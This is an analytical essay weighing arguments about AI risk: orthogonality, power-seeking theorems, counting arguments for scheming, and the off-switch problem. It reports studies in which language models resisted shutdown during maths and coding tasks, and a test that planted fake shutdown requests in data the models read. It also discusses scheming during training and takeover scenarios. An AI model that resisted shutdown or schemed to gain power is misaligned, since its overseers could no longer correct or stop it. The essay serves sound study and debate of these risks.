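Müller and Cannon are also right that humans sometimes revise even their deepest goals. An AI might do so too, especially if its goals were as muddled as ours. Häggström assumes that a final goal can be stable, and concedes that this makes part of the argument slightly circular. He also describes a middle possibility, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that reflection might lead agents towards one of several stable sets of goals, some much better for us than others. Developers would then need to make sure that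 a system started out close to a good set.

### From possible goals to likely goals

Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout removes the equivocation, but the argument still shows only that a superintelligence could have goals disastrous for us. Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of hiding this limit with a motte-and-bailey, in which they defend the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, then argue as if they had shown that harmful goals are likely, or even nearly certain.

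The name of the thesis makes this mistake easier. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", but people often use it to mean "uncorrelated". A reader may therefore think that we can learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, and conclude that an AI will almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with it. That would follow only if the AI's goals were chosen at random. A printing press can print any sequence of letters, and nearly all such sequences are gibberish, but most books make sense because people choose what to print.

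Bostrom mostly avoids this fault, since the paper's conclusion is about what we cannot assume. But he also writes that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. The orthogonality thesis does not support this claim, which is about what is likely. His reason is presumably that a programmer can define pi in a few lines, while nobody knows how to write a definition of human welfare. That reason was stronger in 2012 than it is now for language models, which learn a great deal about human welfare from their training text.

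*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis more carefully. It starts from the premise that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power (a version of instrumental convergence), then before deploying a capable system, developers should not be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This gives them a reason for caution but doesn't imply that disaster is likely.

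To reach a stronger conclusion, the argument needs a premise about how training shapes goals. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, describes AI systems as things that developers grow. Soares worries that these systems may end up with "weird alien drives" and thinks that early signs of such drives are already visible. A full version of this argument might run:

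1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
2. (Unstated) Developers do not write a system's goals into it directly, but reward it in training for behaviour they like.
3. (Unstated) Many different goals would produce that behaviour in training, and some of them would be disastrous in a system with much more power.
4. (Unstated) There is a substantial chance that training and testing will fail to exclude the disastrous goals.
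5. Therefore, there is a substantial chance that a highly intelligent system will have disastrous goals.

The argument now depends mostly on premise 4. The orthogonality thesis is less central, serving as a reply to people who expect intelligence to correct errors from training.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contains evidence for and against premise 4. Bad goals may be hard to detect because advanced systems are difficult to interpret, and a system that planned to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plan. But according to the paper, no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to a failure that would cause a catastrophe. Many of the known cases involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collects keys but ignores the chests they are supposed to open. It is somewhat reassuring that these cases are mild, but an agent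 that simple could not have caused a catastrophe whatever it had learned.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a broader objection, dismissing the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things the two develop together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. As a reply to Bostrom, this is a hasty generalization from evolved minds to all possible minds. The values that come with evolved intelligence are also not always kind, as when a fox uses its intelligence to kill hens. But the objection does count against treating goals as random, because the process that makes a system intelligent also shapes its goals. In AI that process is training, which brings the argument back to premise 4.

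### Would a superintelligence be too clever to misunderstand us?

Some sceptics argue that the paperclip story contradicts itself. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the AI in such stories is brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it causes havoc through basic misunderstandings. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by picking up the head waiter only in a television comedy. In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid".

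The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a similar argument in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023). He says that to turn the world into paperclips, an AI would have to get past every security measure, build its own energy sources and manipulate people. He thinks an AI capable of all this would not be "so stupid" as to decide that only paperclips matter. He adds that language models can already reason well about morality.

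In standard form:

1. An AI able to take over the world would understand what people want from it.
2. (Unstated) An AI that understands what people want from it will do what they want.
3. Therefore, an AI able to take over the world would not turn it into paperclips.

Premise 1 is plausible, but premise 2 rests on a confusion between understanding a wish and being moved by it. A con artist understands that her victim wants to keep his savings, and this understanding helps her steal them. The confusion is easy to miss because "stupid" can describe either someone who misunderstands an instruction or someone who devotes their life to something worthless. Great intelligence rules out only the misunderstanding. Like the argument that Müller and Cannon criticize, this one depends on an equivocation about intelligence.

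Andreessen's point about moral reasoning has the same weakness. A model that argues well about ethics can clearly have the thoughts in the right-hand column of the Go table, but those thoughts may not guide its actions. Pinker also argues that intelligence includes the ability to choose actions that best satisfy conflicting goals. But a system can only balance goals it has, and one whose only goal is to make paperclips has no conflicting goals to balance.

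Both sceptics separate intelligence from goals when it suits their case. Pinker argues in the same article that a clever AI would not want to rule us, because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". Andreessen, in an essay on AI quoted by Fortune (2023), denies that AI wants anything or has goals. By the same reasoning, intelligence would not make an AI want to look after people either. The Stratechery interviewer put a version of this point to Andreessen, asking whether a machine with superhuman intelligence and no will of its own was also a case of orthogonality. Andreessen did not answer the question and instead compared the doomers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness.

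Pinker's argument works against some versions of the case for AI risk. People who warn about AI often compare it to a genie that takes wishes too literally, or to King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch turned his food to gold. If the supposed danger is that a superintelligence will misunderstand what we meant, Pinker is right to find it implausible.

A repaired version would be about how systems acquire their goals, and would apply only to systems trained on human language:

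1. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing learns in detail what people mean and what they value.
2. Developers can therefore train it to act on human values more easily than if they had to define those values from scratch.
3. The system will continue to act on those values when it becomes more capable and meets unfamiliar situations.
4. Therefore, such a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing a crude or alien goal.

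In this version, understanding makes the developers' job easier, but understanding a value doesn't have to mean caring about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* supports premise 1 by observing that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast argues for premise 2 in an interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The host suggests that it should not be very hard to fix models in a persona we are comfortable with, since they start out with an "intricate representation of human values".

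Carlsmith's answer concerns premise 3. Developers cannot test the situation that matters most, because they cannot let an AI take over the world, see that it kills everyone and then retrain it. They can test the AI in less dangerous situations, and good behaviour there is some evidence of how it would behave with real power, though the evidence is weaker if the AI can tell which situations are harmless. Human writing is also full of greed, revenge and deceit, so a model that has learned from it what people value has learned about those too.

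Once their arguments are repaired, the two sides therefore disagree only about how reliably training gives a system the goals its developers intend. Koçak and colleagues found that causal questions like this one were most often at the root of disagreements about existential risk.

### Verdicts

Bostrom's argument that intelligence does not guarantee good goals is sound as stated. A weaker version of the argument that Müller and Cannon reconstruct is also sound: if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals in many environments, we can't dismiss the risk from a superintelligence merely because it would be intelligent. A weaker version of their own argument is sound too. They show that anyone who argues this way must say what "intelligence" means, but they don't show that no single meaning would work.

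The argument that disaster is almost certain because there are so many possible goals cannot be fixed, since nobody picks an AI's goals at random. With added premises about training, a weaker version of the argument for harmful goals is sound, and it gives a reason not to rely on training until there is good evidence that it works. The argument that a superintelligence would be too clever to want only paperclips also has a sound but weaker version, which is that a system trained on human language is unlikely to cause a catastrophe simply by misunderstanding what we asked for.

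## Does instrumental convergence show that real AI systems will seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that we might be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goal. Whatever the goal, it would need to keep running, and money and computers would let it do more. This matters to the case for existential risk because it seems to make the details of an AI's goals unimportant. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would still have a reason to take resources from people and to stop them from switching it off.

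### From many goals to one means

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the argument its best-known form. Both expected AI systems with very different final goals to try to survive, keep those goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. Later writers grouped these aims together as forms of power. In standard form:

1. Power would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
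2. (Unstated) Intelligent agents usually pursue whatever would help them achieve their final goals.
3. Therefore, a superintelligence is likely to pursue power, whatever its final goal.
4. (Unstated) A superintelligence that pursued power would take it from people.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence is likely to disempower humanity.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedges the last step. In 2014, Bostrom wrote only of "the outlines of an argument" for fearing that catastrophe is the default outcome. Others state that step much more confidently.

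Some sceptics think the idea that AI systems will seek power projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker among them. These sceptics argue that AI systems have no human-like appetite for power and therefore won't seek it. This overlooks that an agent can seek power purely as a means, just as someone who hates driving may still buy a car to get to work.

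### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner's team set out to show mathematically that the worry about power-seeking does not depend on human-like instincts. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as positions in a video game, and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

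Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* like this:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for agents that care more about later rewards. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step.

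Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being switched off for good then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

The main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose one move offers a copy of every option that a second move offers, plus some more. Under certain conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the first move as the second. The proof pairs each shuffle that favours the second move with one that favours the first, obtained by swapping some of the rewards.

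Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run therefore does best by staying on. In Pac-Man, for instance, death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

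The mathematics is correct, but it rests on three strong assumptions: that the agent always finds the best policy, that it lives in a finite world it can observe completely, and that every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. The paper acknowledges that even superhuman systems rarely have optimal policies and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It conjectures, but does not prove, that agents with optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

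### Why a share of possible goals is not a probability

A small example shows what goes wrong when people apply the theorem to real systems. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Ignoring ties, there are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. The "off" outcome comes first in six of them, and an "on" outcome comes first in the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, the AI has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on.

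Now suppose that developers train the AI to accept being switched off, and that 90% of the resulting systems rank the "off" outcome first.

| Outcome ranked first | Number of rankings | Chance if all rankings are equally likely | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | 25% | 90% |
| One of the three "on" outcomes | 18 | 75% | 10% |

Training has not changed the list of possible goals, and three quarters of them still favour staying on. But a system trained this way has only a 10% chance of having a goal that favours staying on. If developers instead reward a system only for finishing tasks, and it can't finish them while it is off, the chance that it prefers to stay on might be 99%. The count of goals is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which case we are in.

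Someone who reads the theorem as a forecast about trained systems is equivocating on "tend". In the theorem, optimal policies tend to do something if it is optimal for most shuffles of the rewards, whereas in ordinary speech, systems tend to do something if they usually do it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems give no strong support to fears of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* develops the criticism with an example in which Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. By the same count as before, three quarters of the ways to rank these options put a crime first. But nobody would conclude that Thorstad was lucky to turn out harmless, because his upbringing did not pick a ranking at random.

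This is a good objection to counting, though it doesn't show that AI training is as reliable as a decent upbringing. We have much more experience of how children turn out than of how highly capable AI systems do.

Thorstad's other example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the AI in the small example can have five different dreams after people switch it off, five of the eight outcomes now involve being off, so 62.5% of goals favour shutdown.

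If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers can solve the problem by offering their systems Dreamland. If it seems obvious that a sensible agent would treat the dreams as hardly different from being off, then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states. One could reply that the outcomes of staying on differ in ways that many agents would care about, while dreams do not. This reply is plausible but relies on an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, and counting states was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

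In a forum comment, Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems concern a choice among many possible agents, but adds that later work by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna extends them towards trained agents. Such an extension has to assume something about which goals remain after training, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Useful to have or rational to pursue?

Premise 2 of the original argument has another gap, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, since the attempt would take a lot of time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to develop new technology.

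Gallow finds a motte-and-bailey in the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources. The remark can mean that resources would be useful to the AI, which is easy to defend, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them, which depends on the costs, risks and alternatives.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Most people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Fear of failure is part of the reason, but people also care about others, and many would find world domination unappealing. The conclusion that humanity will lose control follows only if agents want power enough to accept that result.

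It might seem that these replies rely on human values, which an AI need not share. Gallow therefore grants that a superintelligence, named Sia, gets its desires at random, and works out what a perfectly rational Sia would do. In a single choice between two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are. With more options, or a series of choices, three biases can appear:

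- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- It is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases.
- Other things being equal, it is more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later.

The last of these resembles Turner's result. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and Sia is equally likely to want each one most, it has a 90% chance of passing up the first. But a bias towards having more choices can lead Sia to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably play.

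Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both chances may be tiny.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He assumes that the agent's goals are random and that it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under these assumptions, if one position lets the agent do everything a second position does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly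 choose it and will even run some risk to reach it.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every choice in such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain, but an agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we have to know something about the agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

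The prediction is more reliable when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney also answers the point about "more likely" and "likely" by saying that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". This is a fair reply, since people take precautions against much smaller risks. But Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, so we can't derive the 50% figure from the mathematics.

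Premise 4 also needs support, because one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the situation that people who warn about AI have in mind.

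### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Keeping one's goals is the only item on Bostrom's list that holds up fairly well under Gallow's analysis. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require even this. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Suppose an AI makes paperclips until noon and then switches to wanting stamps. Before noon it takes every step towards making paperclips. After noon it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to pursue it. The switch is therefore not irrational in this sense.

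The natural reply is that the AI decides whether to switch while it still wants paperclips, and switching will lead to fewer of them. Refusing to switch is therefore a means to making paperclips, just as locking the factory at night is. Häggström's argument about the paperclip maker that considers preserving ecosystems relied on the same point.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic argues that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by the values they have now, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. If so, these systems would protect their goals whether or not rationality requires it.

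The timing problem shows that a system could be good at planning without trying to preserve its goals, which developers might find useful. But the problem applies only to goal preservation. An AI that doesn't try to preserve its goals could still seek resources to achieve its current one.

### Counting schemers

Another counting argument concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. *Scheming AIs*, a report by Joe Carlsmith, contains two versions. In the strict version, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve most of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high rewards, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

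The hazy version has a weaker conclusion. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high rewards, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A neural network that works on new data has to compute something fairly specific, while one that has only memorized its training data can do anything on new data. By the parody's reasoning, there are "more" networks of the second kind, so training should produce networks that fail on new data. In fact, trained networks usually do quite well on it.

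In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million. A vast number of these fit all 992 examples, and almost all of those give wrong answers for other pairs. The network still learned to add pairs it had not seen.

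Neural networks can represent the bad assignments, as Belrose and Pope show by citing work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Some of these networks were very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training still finds the good ones, so it does not choose at random among the networks that fit the data.

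Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, a rule that gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. The rule gives each face of a die a one-in-six chance, but if we count every angle at which the die might stop, it implies that the die will almost certainly balance on an edge or a corner. Dreamland exploits the same weakness.

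This defeats the strict version of the counting argument. The usual version, as in the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer result. Neural networks don't meet that condition, because training has a strong record of finding solutions that work on new data.

But the parody differs from the original in an important way, because memorizing is easier to detect than scheming. A network that has only memorized its examples fails when someone tests it on new ones, but a schemer would pass ordinary tests on purpose, so good results on such tests are weaker evidence against scheming than against memorizing. Training may also succeed on new data partly because researchers had years to find methods that work, and they may get fewer chances to learn from a capable schemer.

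Belrose and Pope also reply that an AI probably has no separate "goal slot" that training could fill with anything. They think an AI learns many habits of behaviour, and that a goal is just our summary of them. If so, it makes little sense to count goals. But they admit that nobody yet knows which habits would prevail in situations unlike the training data, and a system could do harm there whether or not we describe it as having a goal.

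They go too far when they conclude that, without the principle of indifference, there is very little reason to worry about scheming. Refuting the counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but a developer would still need evidence that a model's good behaviour in training comes from good aims.

### What the repaired argument needs

The original argument can be repaired by replacing the claim about most possible goals with claims about training, planning and opportunity:

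1. There is a substantial chance that training will leave some highly capable system with an aim that matters more to it than leaving people in control.
2. Such a system is likely to plan far enough ahead for power gained now to serve that aim later.
3. It is likely to get an opportunity to gain power over people that is worth taking, given its aim, the risks and its alternatives.
4. A system in this position is likely to take the opportunity.
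5. Therefore, there is a substantial chance that some highly capable system will try to gain power over people.

The size of the chance depends on all four premises. If premise 1 has a probability of 30%, and each later premise has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 15% (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.154). These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the argument can work without assuming that power-seeking is the normal result of training.

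Premise 1 requires more than a slight flaw in a system's goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) gives the example of a system that would be no threat because its only flaw is caring a little too much about people drinking green tea. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. The paper describes milder failures, such as that of an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head.

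To support the claim that language models are less likely to make such mistakes, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. As with Andreessen's point about moral reasoning, this answer shows that the model understands what people want, but not that it would act on that understanding if it had real power. Experiments on whether models let people switch them off are a more direct test of behaviour.

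Premise 2 matters because the benefits of power usually come later. In Turner's model, an agent with γ set to zero cares only about its next reward, so having more options after that gives it no reason to choose one move over another. Developers have a commercial reason to build systems that look further ahead. In 2025, Tarsney described language agents that take an objective from a user, plan how to achieve it, carry out the plan and adjust it as results come in. Tarsney expected developers to make AI systems more agentic because such systems can replace human labour. However, a system can plan well within a task without caring about anything beyond it, so progress on long tasks only partly supports premise 2.

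Premise 3 depends on what the system could get without seizing power. Suppose it values complete success at 100 and failure at 0. If cooperating with people gives it 90, seizing power is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. If cooperating gives it 10, a chance above 10% is enough. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion, finding that most agents would be tempted by near-absolute power unless they already had good prospects or the attempt had large downsides. In a world of many competing systems and institutions, where no one can get close to absolute power, instrumental convergence would be much less useful for predicting what AI systems will do.

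People can influence each of these conditions by improving training, limiting how far ahead a system's aims extend, making power hard to seize, and rewarding cooperation. The original argument made such efforts look almost hopeless because it seemed to apply to nearly any goal a system might have.

### Verdicts

The claim that power would be useful for most final goals is sound as stated, apart from cases like the milk delivery. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence is therefore likely to seek power is sound only in its weaker, repaired form, which depends on what training produces. The argument that trained systems will probably seek power because most possible goals favour it cannot be repaired, and neither can the strict counting argument for scheming. The hazy version of the counting argument is sound if it claims only that good behaviour in training does not rule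 out scheming.

Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms are sound, since they claim only that the usual arguments fail to establish that catastrophe is likely. The timing argument is sound if it claims only that an agent can plan well without protecting its goals. Developers may still build agents that protect them. Belrose and Pope's argument is sound against the strict counting argument, but it doesn't give us a reason to stop worrying about scheming. The argument that machines won't seek power because they lack human instincts is sound only if it means that machines need not want power for its own sake.

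## Can people just unplug a dangerous AI?

Even an AI system that tried to gain power over people would need electricity, so many people answer warnings about AI by saying that someone could switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing still thought such machines were a reason for anxiety.

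In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made this argument: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He added that they would then turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite this remark in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and note that by 2023 Schmidt regarded AI as an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

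### What the argument leaves unsaid

In standard form:

1. Every AI system runs on computers that people can switch off.
2. (Unstated) People would notice the danger in time.
3. (Unstated) They would agree to act.
4. (Unstated) They would know which computers to switch off.
5. (Unstated) They could bear the cost of doing without the system.
6. (Unstated) Nothing would prevent them from switching it off.
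7. Therefore, AI does not pose an existential risk.

Each unstated premise leaves out a possibility. A system might do its damage before anyone notices, or so gradually that no day seems the right one to stop it. People might notice but disagree about whether to stop it. The system's owner may be making money from it, and an attacker using it to cause harm will want to keep it running.

Finding the right computers could also be hard. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful AI systems run on many machines at once, so there is no single plug to pull. If a developer has published a model, strangers may be running copies that the developer can't reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that authorities can't shut down AI hardware unless they know where it is, and recommends tracking chip shipments.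 In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need that emerged was working out who or what was behind the attack.

How disruptive it is to unplug an AI depends on what else relies on it. Users would be annoyed to lose a chatbot, but switching off software that runs a power grid could put hospitals at risk.

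Shutdown could still work despite these gaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes an "off switch" for AI development as part of the most viable way to avoid catastrophe. But this switch consists of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that people still have to build, whereas the unplug argument assumes they already exist. The argument also works only if all five unstated premises are true. If each has a 90% probability of being true if the earlier ones are, the probability that all five are true is about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590).

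Premise 6 begs the question when the AI is a superintelligence. It assumes that people could keep control of a system that greatly exceeds them at planning and persuasion, which is the point in dispute.

### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

The usual reply comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out in 2016 that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In standard form:

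1. A machine with an objective will do whatever helps it achieve that objective.
2. Being switched off would stop it from achieving its objective.
3. Therefore, it will try to avoid being switched off.

This is instrumental convergence applied to a single case, and it needs no survival instinct, since the robot cares only about coffee.

But the reply can make the opposite mistake by assuming an agent that plans around its own survival. An ordinary coffee machine can't make coffee when it's unplugged either, but it does nothing to prevent that. Premise 1 applies only to a system that represents its own shutdown as an obstacle, can act on it, and has no other goal that outweighs making coffee. A robot that also wanted to obey its owner, for example, might let the owner switch it off.

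In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies with a story about his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. The request also gives the agent information, because people who urgently want to stop it may know about a danger it has missed.

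When Krakovna and János Kramár extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that does perfectly on the training cases. Thorstad objects that someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes. The criticism is fair, but Thorstad's own reply also relies on training. The dog in his example drops what it has found because it cares what its owner wants, and an agent will do the same only if training has made it care.

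### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues worked out when a robot would benefit from leaving its off switch enabled. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, who knows which.

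| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | +5 |

A robot that is unsure whether an action is good does best by letting the human decide, because the human will stop the action only if it is bad. If the robot is certain the action is worth +10, its expected payoff is 10 whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by deferring.

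The result changes if the human sometimes makes the wrong choice, say 20% of the time. Deferring is still worth 3 on average to the unsure robot (0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10). But a robot that is 90% sure the action is good expects 8 from acting and only 7 from deferring, so it acts. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not give an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

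The game adds a premise missing from the coffee argument, that a machine has a reason to bypass its off switch if it is more confident in its own judgement than in ours. It also suggests that a remedy is to build machines that are suitably unsure what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

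This remedy has limits. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an uncertain AI might not value learning what people want, and that even if it did, it might not be sure that deferring to them would help it learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. They also find that a robot that is too uncertain is of little use.

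A larger difficulty is that their robot is designed to pursue what the human wants, and people who warn about AI doubt that training reliably produces such a goal. If a system's only goal is to make paperclips, and it has no uncertainty about this, nothing people tell it about that goal would give it a reason to defer.

### What language models do when someone tells them to stop

In the best-known test, which drew attention in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

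Google DeepMind's interpretability team then found that still clearer instructions, which told the models how to comply, eliminated the resistance in three leading models, even when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original result.

That is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but Russell's reply doesn't depend on such a drive. A model that resists shutdown because it still has maths problems to solve is behaving like the robot in his coffee example. However, the coffee argument doesn't suggest that a clearly worded instruction could be enough to stop the resistance.

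Thorstad also points out that resistance in this test would have harmed nobody. In June 2026, he warned against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. Two more studies, covering a wider range of tasks, appeared that autumn.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished programming and computing tasks, and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in the three sets of tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller number of tests without the signature check, and in a third experiment they planted fake requests in data the models read while working. The table gives results from Terminal-Bench, the set with the highest overall rate.

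| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

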